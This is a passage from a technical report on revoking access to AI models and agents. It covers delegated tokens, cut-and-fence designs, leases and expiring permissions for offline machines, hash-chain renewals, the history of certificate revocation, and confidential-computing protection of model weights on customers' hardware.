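Providers can instead shorten the lives of tokens, but a long task then has to renew its token repeatedly. A fast agent can still do a great deal before even a short-lived token expires, so South proposes limiting the number of operations as well. An agent with 50 operations left can perform at most 50 more, however late the revocation arrives. But a copied token works at every server that accepts it, so those servers must share a running total to enforce the limit. This requires the kind of central record that self-contained tokens let them avoid.

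Another approach is to notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to check. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one service notifies others of security events such as a revoked session. If the user's employer dismisses her, its login system can send a message to every subscribed service, and each can end her sessions immediately. South describes a related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, which lets a login system directly order a service to end a particular account's session.

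Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation works on a similar principle. In one test on Kabinet's blog, the tester disabled an account, and Microsoft rejected its old token about 25 seconds later, even though the account was active again by then. Logging in again did not immediately restore access, and Microsoft's documentation warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. So a pushed revocation can keep blocking a user after the provider has reversed its decision, which matters if the cutoff was a mistake.

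Pushed events reach only the services that have agreed to receive them, and messages can get lost, so services also need a time limit, as in Stubblebine's method.

### When agents pass authority on

South considers OAuth to work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation. Revocation becomes much harder when agents delegate parts of their authority to other agents, especially across companies.

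Suppose a buyer at the charity authorises agent A to order medical supplies worth up to $5,000 until 17:00. A delegates the syringe order to a specialised agent B, with a limit of $500. A can do this online by asking the supplier's authorisation server for a narrower token, a procedure called token exchange. It can also do this offline if its token is a macaroon, a type that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer.

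A macaroon relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a hash that somebody can compute only with a secret key. The supplier has a secret k and gives A the text of its permission, p, with a tag t₀. A then writes a restriction, r, and computes a new tag from the old one:

t₀ = MAC(k, p)

t₁ = MAC(t₀, r)

A gives B the permission, the restriction and t₁, but keeps t₀ secret. When B places an order, the supplier uses k to recompute t₀ and then t₁, and accepts the order if the tag matches and the order complies with both the permission and the restriction. B cannot remove the restriction because it cannot compute t₀ from t₁. It can add a restriction of its own and pass the result to another agent, C. The supplier does not learn that B or C exists until that agent uses its token.

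At 10:00 the buyer discovers that A has been ordering the wrong items and withdraws its grant.

| Time | Event | B's token made offline | B's token issued by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | A delegates to B | The server has no record of it | The server records that B's token depends on A's |
| 9:30 | B reserves syringes and schedules a job to confirm the order at 11:00 | The supplier accepts | The supplier accepts |
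| 10:00 | The buyer withdraws A's grant | The server cancels A's token | The server cancels both tokens |
| 10:05 | B tries to order more | The tag is valid, so the supplier accepts | The supplier refuses if it checks with the server, and otherwise accepts until the token expires |
| 11:00 | The scheduled job runs | The supplier confirms the 9:30 order | The supplier confirms the 9:30 order |

South calls revocation in such systems a critical and largely unsolved problem, because no mechanism automatically passes the buyer's decision along a chain of offline tokens. The supplier could solve it for the 10:05 order because B's macaroon contains the text of A's original permission. The supplier could look up whether that permission still stands and, if not, refuse everything derived from it. But every order would then need a lookup, and A would have gained little by delegating offline. With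 token exchange, A waits for the server at the start instead.

### Work already in progress

Neither kind of token stops the 11:00 job, because the supplier checked B's authority at 9:30 and has no reason to check it again. Cutting the agents off from their hosted model would not stop it either. The agents could not plan further steps, but the supplier's computers would still confirm the order without any input from them.

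Zhu and Wang study this situation, using the example of a controller that cancels an agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, while a remote worker still completes a queued job. Both MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request. An acknowledgement means only that the other side received the request, so the work may still go ahead.

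The design has two main steps. The first, a "cut", permanently records that a grant has ended, after which nobody can create new authority from it. Each service that can carry out an action then puts up a "fence", a rule that rejects any later action relying on the old grant. A service may accept work between the cut and its own fence, but it must issue a receipt for each item. The services must also account for every message in transit between them, since two services can each report an empty queue while a job is travelling from one to the other.

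In the syringe example, the supplier would check the 11:00 job against its fence before confirming the order, and reject the job. The revocation delay for the whole task ends when every service has put up its fence and finished the work it accepted beforehand.

The system reports a grant as finished only if every service has supplied complete evidence. It reports the grant as still active if it finds live work, and the outcome as unknown if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as success, so the outcome stays unknown indefinitely if a supplier offers no way to query its jobs, block them or make them expire.

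Zhu and Wang built a local version and ran 17 test cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The action still went through in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one that used only a cut. It failed in both cases that used a cut and a fence, and in two others, one where the system restarted and one where a process had out-of-date information. A separately written checker gave the same result in all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

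These results support the claim that the fence caused the difference in outcomes, because the scheduled action was the same in each comparison. However, the designers chose the cases, which ran on a single local system with no real cloud services attached. For the method to work commercially, suppliers must agree to install fences and issue honest receipts, but they may see little benefit in helping customers cancel orders.

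### Which grants a system has to remember

Revocation can also remove authority that should remain. Suppose a second buyer at the charity has separately authorised B to order syringes. When the first buyer withdraws A's grant, B should lose the authority it got through A but keep what the second buyer gave it. Zhu and Wang let B continue a task in such a case only if B explicitly switches to the second buyer's grant and that grant is sufficient on its own.

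*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system must keep more than a list of current permissions to apply a rule like this. It compares two cases. In both, an organisation authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2 to export some data. In the second, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. Each agent has the same permissions in both cases, but if the organisation then revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 must stop in the first case and may continue in the second.

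The number of such hidden differences grows very fast as agents are added. Choi and colleagues imagine a chain in which the organisation authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent N. They add any selection of extra grants that skip forward along the chain. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and none changes who can pass authority to whom. Yet each could affect whether an agent keeps access after a later revocation, so 2^(N(N−1)/2) different situations, or about 35 trillion for 10 agents, look the same on a list of permissions.

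Storing the differences takes only 45 bits, which is enough to distinguish 35 trillion possibilities. In general, the memory required grows in proportion to N if permissions are never withdrawn and to N² if they can be. A system can save memory by letting each agent receive a given permission from only one source, but then the second buyer's grant to B could not serve as a backup.

An AI agent that works out from its notes whether it still has permission may get the answer wrong. Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but required opposite answers after a revocation. Given a short extract of the history, no model got both answers right in more than two pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, each model got both right in 15 or 16 pairs.

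The low scores may reflect missing information rather than bad reasoning, since an extract can omit the grant needed to decide the case. In other tests, though, models answered wrongly even when the records were adequate. Either way, the service that carries out the action should check the authoritative record itself and ignore what the agent concludes about its own permissions.

### Coming back under another name

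The measures described so far end one permission, but the person behind it may get another. South warns that revoking an agent's credentials can leave its registration and its trusted relationships with other services in place. He recommends also removing the agent's identity from all connected systems, though this does not stop somebody from registering again.

Faster revocation helps little against a user who returns quickly. Suppose a provider takes a day to notice misuse and the user needs 10 minutes to open another account. Even if each revocation is instant, the user has access for 24 hours out of every 24 hours and 10 minutes, or more than 99% of the time. Shortening the revocation delay from 23 minutes to 5 seconds would make almost no difference. To reduce the user's access substantially, the provider has to detect misuse sooner or make new accounts harder to get.

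To support its growth, MCP let any program register itself with a server and obtain credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw where registration is open to the public, because it creates many clients with no link to an accountable person or company. Blocking one of them achieves little when its owner can register a replacement automatically.

A banned user can also regain access with a stolen key. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026) reports that Truffle Security found nearly 2,863 Google Cloud keys in the code of public websites. The keys originally only identified projects for billing. When a developer switched on the Gemini API in the same project, the published key gained access to it without explicit warning. Revoking such a key to stop the person misusing it also cuts off the real customer until she replaces it.

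A third route is a proxy service, which forwards other people's requests through its own accounts, so the provider sees the proxy's payment details and network addresses instead of the user's. If the provider closes one account, the proxy can move its users to another, perhaps without their noticing. Legitimate resellers work the same way technically, so a ban on all forwarding would hurt honest businesses. The provider would do better to require resellers to give each user a stable identifier, so that it can block one user without blocking the rest.

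Providers could make it harder for banned customers to return by checking customers' identities. A passport or company registration is harder to replace than an email address, so a provider that records it can recognise a banned person who applies again. Checks could also separate groups of users, which Anthropic could not do by nationality in June 2026. They would probably deter casual offenders and raise the price of fake accounts. They would do much less against stolen keys, because the real customer has already passed the check, or against a proxy whose operator passes the check and then lets anybody use it.

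Identity checks can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Many users tell a chatbot about their health, money or legal troubles. A provider that links those conversations to passports holds records that thieves, police forces and litigants would want. South observes the same tension for agents, where the traceability that auditors need also makes it possible to track a person across services and build a sensitive profile. Refugees without valid papers, people whose country issues documents that the provider does not accept, and dissidents who cannot safely give their names would lose access.

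Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. South discusses anonymous credentials, which let someone prove a single fact, such as being authorised to see medical data, without revealing who they are. Such a credential could give each person one fixed pseudonym per provider. The provider could then ban that pseudonym without ever learning the person's name, and the person could not get another. South cautions that such methods are still difficult to fit into existing identity standards and regulations. They also would not help the refugee, because somebody still has to check her papers before issuing the credential.

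## Permissions that expire after a set time or amount of use

A permission that lasts longer than a hosted service's 15-minute token but works the same way can be used on a machine with no connection. The provider renews the permission whenever it is in contact with the machine, and stops renewing it to withdraw access.

### Leases

Computer scientists call a permission that expires after a set time a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. Their paper deals with office computers that kept their own copies of files from a shared server. In their example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a 10-second lease. If the user runs the program again 5 seconds later, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server, but after 10 seconds it has to contact the server again.

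In return, the server doesn't allow changes to the program until every workstation with a lease has approved them. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease runs out and then makes the change, because the workstation must by then have stopped using its copy. A provider that stops renewing a laptop's permission can be equally sure that the laptop will stop using the AI system, although this may take days.

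In the prototype of the earlier Andrew file system, workstations checked with the server every time they used a file, which overloaded it. The revised version in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to tell workstations about changes. If a message got lost, a workstation could go on using old data, so workstations also checked with the server every ten minutes.

Gray and Cheriton recorded one workstation's file requests while it recompiled a large program. When the workstation had to check with the server each time it used a cached file, those checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. A 10-second lease cut total traffic by 27%, to within 4.5% of the level under a lease that never expired. This result does not show that a short lease is enough for offline use, because Gray and Cheriton wanted to reduce messages and assumed that failures were rare. A hospital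 laptop already sends few messages, and it needs permission that lasts through a satellite outage.

Some of their refinements do carry over. For programs that everyone used, they proposed that the server broadcast a lease renewal to all workstations at regular intervals. To replace such a program, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the current leases to end, so it doesn't need a list of who has a copy. A provider could renew permissions on laptops the same way. They also showed that a server that loses its record of leases in a crash can wait for them all to expire, as long as it has kept a record of the longest term it ever granted. A provider that loses its records of offline permissions could use the same method to work out when the last one will have ended.

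### Choosing the term

Let L be the time a permission lasts and r the time between renewals while the machine is connected, with L at least as long as r. If the charity's laptop renews its permission every hour and each renewal lasts 24 hours, it has between 23 and 24 hours left when the satellite link fails. It stops running the AI system if the outage lasts longer than the time left.

How often this happens depends on how long outages last. A simple assumption is that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that the chance of an outage lasting longer than x is e^(−x/m). An outage is equally likely to begin at any point between two renewals, so the time left on the permission is equally likely to be anything from L − r to L. Averaging e^(−x/m) over that range gives the share of outages that stop the machine:

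(m/r)(e^(−(L−r)/m) − e^(−L/m))

The table uses hourly renewals and outages that last 4 hours on average.

| Permission lasts | Outages that stop the laptop | Average time left at a random revocation | Time left just after a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 69% | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 42% | 3.5 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 hours | 15% | 7.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 hours | 6% | 11.5 hours | 12 hours |
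| 24 hours | 0.3% | 23.5 hours | 24 hours |

The third column assumes that the provider revokes the permission at a random point between renewals and that the laptop loses contact at that moment. On average, the laptop last renewed the permission half an hour (r/2) earlier, so the time left is L − r/2. The last column assumes that the user deliberately disconnects just after a renewal.

If a laptop stays connected, its next renewal is refused within an hour of the revocation. The software can then stop immediately or keep running until its current permission expires. Stopping immediately ends access sooner, but the refusal must then be signed, like any other revocation notice.

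Each hour added to the permission's length, L, gives a thief one more hour of use but helps the hospital less than the hour before. If outages average 4 hours, every 2.8 hours added to L halves the share of outages that stop the laptop. With one outage a week, a 2-hour permission stops the laptop about 36 times a year and leaves the hospital without the model for about 143 hours. A 24-hour permission stops it about once in seven years. Renewing more often helps much less than lengthening the permission. Even with a renewal every minute, a 2-hour permission would run out in 61% of outages.

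These results depend on the exponential assumption, under which an outage that has already lasted a day will last another 4 hours on average. By then, hospital staff would reasonably suspect that something had broken the dish. If one outage in 20 came from a group averaging 72 hours and the rest still averaged 4, a 24-hour permission would run out in 3.9% of outages. Tripling the permission to 72 hours would only lower that to 1.9%. A provider should therefore look at its customers' longest outages as well as the average length.

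The formula also assumes that the laptop reconnects for long enough to renew before the next outage, and that outages are unrelated to revocations. Both assumptions can fail in a war. The formula leaves out who the customer is and how much harm the model could do, which matter as much to the choice of L.

### Limits on the amount of use

A provider can also limit how much a machine does before its next renewal. It might allow 1,000 questions or a certain number of tokens (the short pieces of words that providers use to measure text, not login tokens).

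A time limit sets when misuse ends, but the amount of misuse before then depends on the computer's speed. In 24 hours, a laptop that produces 20 tokens a second can write about 1.7 million tokens, while a server that produces 5,000 a second can write 432 million. A limit of 1,000 questions caps the total on either machine. However, a thief can save the last question for ten years, so the revocation delay has no upper limit.

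Use limits work best against misuse that requires many queries, such as writing fraudulent emails to thousands of people. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison may need only a few dozen answers, and a limit low enough to stop them would make the model useless to a hospital. A use limit alone also does not satisfy a sanctions order that requires service to end by a certain date.

A use limit also creates a risk that honest users will run out during an emergency. A hospital that asks 300 questions a day can work for three days on an allowance of 1,000. After an earthquake it might ask 1,500 in a day and run out by the afternoon, perhaps while the satellite link it needs to renew the allowance is down. A time limit lasts the same time however busy the staff are. A provider can set both limits and end the permission when either is reached. The use limit can then be generous, because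 it only has to prevent bulk misuse.

An offline machine can count uses itself, without the shared total that a hosted service needs, if the permission works only on that machine. Otherwise the owner could copy the permission to ten laptops and ask ten times as many questions. Each permission therefore has to identify a secret key that never leaves one machine's hardware.

### Clocks, counters and signed renewals

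On an ordinary laptop, the owner can defeat a 24-hour permission by setting the clock back every morning. The software can resist this by recording the latest clock reading and refusing to run if the clock later shows an earlier time. But the owner can copy the whole disk on the first day, then restore both the copy and the old clock setting each evening. This erases the record of later times, so the software does not detect the change. Restoring the disk also resets a used-up allowance of questions. Signing the record does not help because the old copy has a valid signature.

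Security engineers call this a rollback attack. The usual defence is a counter in a security chip. The counter can only go up, and restoring the disk does not change it. Whenever the software saves the number of questions left, it raises the counter and saves the counter's new value in the same record. When the software next starts, it compares the saved value with the chip's counter. If the counter is at 57 and the saved value is 41, the record is an old copy and the software will not run.

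If the software answers a question before raising the counter, the owner can read the answer and cut the power before the question is counted. If it raises the counter first, an honest user can lose a question she paid for when the power fails. Some counters are also slow or wear out after a limited number of changes, so a designer might deduct questions in blocks of 50 and accept that a crash can waste a whole block.

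To enforce a time limit, the machine needs a clock that has its own battery and that the owner cannot set. A clock that loses 2 seconds a day is only a minute slow after a month, so ordinary inaccuracy hardly matters. Gray and Cheriton point out that the direction of an error matters more, because a holder whose clock runs slow may use a lease that has ended, while one whose clock runs fast only renews too early. If the battery fails, the safe response is therefore for the machine to stop until the next renewal, although this means an honest owner can lose the use of it because of a worn-out part.

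A cheaper clock could count only the hours when the machine is on, which would in effect turn the time limit into a limit on use. The owner could then spread a 24-hour permission over a month by switching the machine off between questions.

The provider also has to prevent the owner from saving up renewals. If a signed message grants 24 hours from receipt, the owner can store it and load it next month. The machine therefore includes a new random number in each request, and the provider signs that number together with the term. The machine accepts only a reply containing that number, and counts the 24 hours from the moment it sent the request. A courier can carry the request out of an isolated network and bring the reply back. If the courier can only carry messages in, the renewal needs a fixed end date instead, and the machine has to rely on its protected clock.

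Expiring permissions fail if the hardware's owner can read the model weights and so run them with software that ignores the permission. The provider therefore has to encrypt the weights and protect the software that checks the permission, or have the chip enforce the permission.

### Daily proof from a chain of hashes

A provider could sign a new permission for every machine every day, but the cryptographer Silvio Micali found a way to renew permissions with much shorter messages. He called the scheme Novomodo, and Micali (2014), in *Scalable certificate validation and simplified PKI management*, a patent, covers a version of it. For a permission that may last up to a year, the provider picks a random secret x₀ and applies a hash function H to it 365 times:

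x₁ = H(x₀), x₂ = H(x₁), …, x₃₆₅ = H(x₃₆₄)

The provider then signs one year-long permission containing the last value, x₃₆₅. If the permission still stands on day 1, the provider releases x₃₆₄. The machine hashes it once and checks that the result is x₃₆₅. On day 30 the provider releases x₃₃₅, which the machine hashes 30 times. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so a user with the value for day 30 cannot work out the one for day 31. To revoke the permission on day 31, the provider releases no further values.

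With a modern hash function, each value is 32 bytes long. It doesn't need its own signature or have to stay secret once released, so any website, courier or radio station can pass it on. The FM channel that Schulman and colleagues used for revocations could send one value in about 0.6 seconds, ignoring overhead, or renew 50,000 machines in a little over eight hours. Staff on an isolated network could type the value as 64 hexadecimal characters.

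Computers now sign messages so quickly that the saving in computation matters less than in the 1990s. The scheme also helps security, since the key that signs the yearly permissions can stay offline. Rivest praised it for letting an online server revalidate certificates that an offline authority had issued. If the secrets x₀ are kept elsewhere, an attacker who breaks into the server that distributes the daily values cannot produce the next day's value.

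The system still needs a clock as well as the chain. A value for day 30 proves that day 30 has arrived, because the provider would not have released it sooner, but it cannot rule out that day 31 has arrived too.

Suppose the provider suspends a permission by withholding the values for days 31 to 39, then resumes on day 40. Anyone can hash the day 40 value to get the missing ones, so an auditor could not later tell that there had been a suspension. Li and Feigenbaum advise against putting certificates on hold because it makes auditing harder, and recommend revoking them and issuing new ones later. A provider using hash chains should likewise start a new chain after a suspension.

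### Revocation lists or recent proof

Website certificates have had expiry dates for decades. Traditionally a certificate lasted a year or more, and its issuer regularly published a signed list of the certificates it had revoked early. Rivest argued against such lists in 1998, because someone who wants evidence from today cannot get it from a weekly list. He wanted the certificate's holder to supply recent proof of its validity, and thought the simplest proof was a newly issued certificate. A server could then reject anyone whose evidence was too old without storing anything about the request, which would also make the server harder to overload.

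He treated stolen keys separately. An owner would register her key with a "suicide bureau", which would collect signed notices that a key was no longer safe. The bureau would also give her a dated "certificate of health" as confirmation that it had received no such notice about her key, and she would show this along with her other certificates.

In *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied that Rivest's objections depended partly on assumptions about where people use revocation lists. They analysed three settings, found that lists were the most efficient method in some, and proposed a list-based scheme called "revocation on demand".

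In Li and Feigenbaum's example, a list suits a company web server that checks many employees' certificates, because the server can download one list and use it for every check. A shopper's browser would have to download thousands of irrelevant entries to check only a few certificates. By this reasoning, a list suits the gateway of a hosted model, which handles requests from thousands of customers. An offline machine needs to check only its own permission, so Rivest's approach, which relies on recent proof that a permission is still valid, suits it better.

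Naor and Nissim's *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* (1998) describes an intermediate design, which arranges the list as a search structure that allows efficient proof of whether a particular certificate is on it. For a list of a million entries, a proof might need a few dozen hashes, or about a kilobyte. This is much longer than Micali's 32 bytes, but the issuer does not have to keep a separate chain for each certificate.

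According to Li and Feigenbaum, McDaniel and Rubin also disputed Rivest's view that whoever accepts a certificate bears the risk. They argued that a shopper who sends her card number to an impostor has limited liability, while the merchant loses reputation. Li and Feigenbaum replied that most of that damage is done when the merchant's key is stolen, and that only the shopper can refuse the certificate. If an insurer covers her, it can refuse to pay unless she proves her evidence was recent enough. An AI provider could similarly require a tamper-proof log from each machine before renewing its permission. The log would reveal a breach afterwards if the machine came back online.

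### Web certificates in 2026

Browsers began asking the issuer about each certificate as an alternative to long revocation lists. According to *Revocation* (Huston, 2026), this let the issuer see which sites people visited and when, and required its server to be working whenever anyone opened a secure page. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, was answering about 340 billion of these requests a month, or some 140,000 a second. It has since ended the service. Google's Chrome, the dominant browser, had already stopped making such checks in 2012.

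An online check could be nearly as out of date as a revocation list. In Huston's example from 2022, a browser could keep using the reply to a check for seven days. A revocation list that Let's Encrypt issued in April 2026 was valid for nine days.

Long revocation lists also become expensive when many certificates must be revoked at the same time. Liu, Tome and colleagues found that issuers had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites were serving, and that checking for revocation often took a lot of time and data. After the Heartbleed software flaw exposed private keys in 2014, the internet company Cloudflare estimated that publishing its enlarged list cost an extra $400,000 a month. With expiry, a mass revocation adds no cost, because the issuer only has to stop renewing the certificates.

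Browser makers have gone back to using lists, in a more compact form. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compressed 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data into a 1.3-megabyte filter that a browser can store and search by itself. Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Certificates typically lasted one or two years before Let's Encrypt began issuing 90-day ones in 2015. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the maximum lifetime of its certificates will fall to 45 days by February 2028, and industry rules will limit every issuer to 47 days from March 15, 2029.

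In 2011, Google's Adam Langley had made a more radical proposal, to issue certificates that last only a few days and not revoke them at all. An issuer's server could then fail for six hours without anyone noticing, because websites would still have valid certificates. Let's Encrypt made certificates lasting 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone in January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*), though Huston wrote that April that he knew of nobody who had tried Langley's idea. The short-lived certificates remain optional, and the issuer has said it has no plans to make them the default (Help Net Security, *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*). The vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days.

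Huston doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 helps much, because attackers now finish their work in minutes or hours. He is right about a thief who uses a stolen key at once, but a shorter lifetime still limits how long a thief can keep using it. The 160-hour certificate helps more. It expires in about the time that the old revocation lists and online status replies took to go out of date, so a website gets roughly the protection that revocation offered, even if no browser checks for revocation.

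The main obstacle to short terms has been renewal. Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day term for its certificates in 2015 because it was short enough to encourage websites to automate renewal but long enough to renew by hand. It is comfortable with shorter terms now because automation is common. A web server is nearly always online, so it can renew every few days without anyone's help. A ship at sea or an isolated network that depends on couriers still needs a term long enough for manual renewal, as websites did in 2015.

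### Offline periods for software, music and films

Companies that sell software and entertainment have long used leases for offline customers, usually with much longer terms. Microsoft requires subscribers to its Office programs to connect at least once every 30 days. If they don't, they can still open and print documents but cannot edit them. Spotify also asks listeners to go online every 30 days to keep their downloaded music. Apple gives customers 30 days to start a rented film and 48 hours to finish it after they start, which combines a fixed time limit with one triggered by use.

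A 30-day term makes sense for these companies because a cheat costs them at most a month's subscription, while locking out a paying customer on a long trip could lose them that customer for good. A thief with a capable AI model could do far more damage in an afternoon, so an AI provider has reason to choose a shorter term, even though customers are used to a month.

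## Encrypted models on customers' own machines and phones

A provider can encrypt a model's weights and send the key separately to stop customers from running the model without the software that checks their permission. But the customer's machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, because methods of computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI inference (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025). The machine must therefore keep the decrypted weights where the customer cannot read them.

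### Trusted execution environments and attestation

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, so whoever administers the machine can copy the weights once a program has decrypted them. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the memory that the protected software uses, does not give the operating system the key, and disables debugging tools that could show what the software is doing.

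The provider also needs to confirm remotely that the machine has such an environment and is running the right software in it, which it can do through attestation. When the protected software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a private key tied to that chip. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so the provider can check that the signed hash comes from a genuine chip. The provider can also check that the hash matches the approved software, which would rule out a version that the customer has altered to save a copy of the weights.

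Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from a computer's main processor, so the protection has to cover both chips and the connection between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this. Each GPU has an identity key fused into it and starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The main processor must have its own protected environment, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV, and the two chips exchange encrypted data. A weakness in the Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA GPU.

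### From delivery to cut-off

NVIDIA has published a design for companies that want to run their best models on customers' premises without handing over the weights. Suppose the medical charity runs such a model on a server at its head office. The process has five steps:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the charity, which stores the file on an ordinary disk.
2. The charity's server starts the approved software in the protected environment, and the hardware signs a report of what is running.
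3. A key server checks the report and looks up whether the charity still has permission.
4. If both are in order, the key server sends the key in a form that only the protected environment can read.
5. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model answers questions without further contact.

The provider can refuse the key only before step 4. If the key server sends the key at 9:00 and the provider revokes the charity's permission at 9:01, the model keeps running until the charity's server loses the weights. As with any offline model, the provider cannot watch for misuse, and in NVIDIA's design the customer also controls what the machine logs.

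| When the provider revokes | What happens if the key has no expiry | What happens if the key lasts 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the key server sends the key | The model never starts | The model never starts |
| One minute after it sends the key | The model runs until the server restarts | The model runs for up to 23 hours and 59 minutes |
| While the server is switched off | The model does not start again | The model does not start again |

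The table assumes that the key exists only in protected memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so each restart requires a new key that the key server can withhold. However, the customer chooses when to restart, and a server with backup power can run for months. Honest customers can also lose access by accident. If a storm takes down the power and the satellite link together, a field hospital loses its model even if its generator starts a minute later, because it can't get a new key without the link.

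The provider can avoid this by letting the machine save the key in sealed form, meaning the hardware encrypts it so that only the same software on the same chip can read it. The hospital can then restart the machine offline, but restarting it no longer ends a thief's access.

An expiring key works in either case. When the term ends, the software must erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because the model can run without the key once the weights are decrypted. The machine also needs a protected clock and a defence against rollback. A machine that renews in time can keep the weights in memory, so renewal doesn't have to interrupt the model.

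Re-keying means encrypting the weights again under a new key. On its own, it does not affect a machine that already has the old key and file. Its main use is to withdraw a flawed version of a model, because the key server can stop issuing the old version's key and issue only the replacement's. If each customer also has a separate key, a leaked key unlocks only that customer's file.

A machine on an isolated network cannot reach an outside key server, so the provider has to install one on site. That server then needs its own permission to work offline. If the provider loads it with 30 daily keys, the site can keep running the model for up to 30 days after a revocation, even though each key lasts only a day. The local key server also becomes an obvious target for attackers. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* requires dedicated hardware for the component that stores the keys, although the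 rest of that version of the design uses open-source software.

### Two early designs

Researchers worked on this problem before large language models were common. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) was designed to let customers run a company's model on their own computers while the company kept as much control as it would have over a hosted model. It used Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment. After attestation, the company sends the weights, the hardware seals them, and the customer needs no further contact with the company.

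This arrangement gives the company no way to revoke access later, so MLCapsule offers two ways to limit use. The protected software can count queries and stop at a limit set during installation, or it can answer only queries whose hashes the customer has sent to the company and the company has signed. The second method lets the company revoke access between any two queries without reading them, but it requires a connection for every query. It would suit an intelligence agency that has a network and wants to keep its documents secret, but it would not work on a ship without a connection.

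Hanzlik and colleagues prove that a customer running MLCapsule learns no more about the weights than she would by querying a hosted model. The proof assumes that the encryption is sound and that nobody can forge an attestation report. The second assumption was already doubtful, because other researchers had recently broken SGX so badly that Hanzlik's team advised against using the generation available at the time.

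Protection also slowed the models down. VGG-16, an image-recognition network, took 1.55 times as long (1,145 milliseconds instead of 736), and MobileNet, a smaller network designed for phones, took 2.16 times as long. SGX left only about 90 megabytes of protected memory for the application, so the software could load and decrypt a network one layer at a time. The largest dense layer tested (one in which every input affects every output) took about 97 milliseconds instead of 5. Language models consist largely of dense layers, so the slowdown would probably have been much worse for them.

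*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for phones that gives the vendor more control. The phone stores an encrypted model, and the vendor sends the key each time the protected software starts, unless the customer's licence has expired. Once the model is running, the customer can use it repeatedly without contacting the vendor, because the phone keeps the model locked in memory between queries. Each key also depends on a random number specific to that copy of the model, which prevents the user from reverting to an older version.

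The system keeps the user's recordings from the vendor and the model from the user, even if she controls the phone's operating system, though Bayerl and colleagues assume that she does not attack the hardware. They tested it on a development board similar to a phone, with a model that recognises ten spoken words. Processing 100 one-second recordings took 387 milliseconds with protection and 379 without, a slowdown of about 2%, and accuracy stayed at 75%. These results were encouraging, but the model was only 49 kilobytes, and a 100-gigabyte language model is about two million times larger.

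MLCapsule lets an honest customer restart offline, while Offline Model Guard lets the vendor end access at the next restart. Neither design sets a time limit, so a provider would have to add one to cap the revocation delay.

### Large models on GPUs in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's protected GPUs removed the memory limit that constrained MLCapsule, and several companies now use them to put proprietary models on other people's premises. Google does this with Gemini. SC Media reports that the air-gapped version is generally available and the connected version is in preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes protecting the weights with confidential virtual machines (protected environments that hold a whole operating system) and Intel's attestation. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini on its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after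 Hopper.

According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, also protects its weights this way on Dell's on-premises servers, and the speech-recognition company Deepgram does so with the security company Fortanix. Fortanix (2026) sells software that releases a provider's keys only to environments that pass attestation. The machine may also belong to a third party. Cirrascale (2026), a cloud company, offers Gemini in its own data centres, so Google has to protect the weights from both Cirrascale and its customers.

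Protection now slows models only slightly if the software is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running on one eight-GPU server with and without protection. Protection reduced output by about 1 to 3% on a well-configured system, but by 30 to 40% with standard software or unsuitable settings. It reduced the speed of training by 10 to 13%.

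The delay came from encrypting communication, while the arithmetic inside the GPU was as fast as before. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up because a model may need hundreds of instructions to produce one piece of text. In a simulated model with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Sending the instructions in a bundle reduced this to 1.04 times. GPUs that share a model also have to encrypt the data they exchange, which is why one large model lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four.

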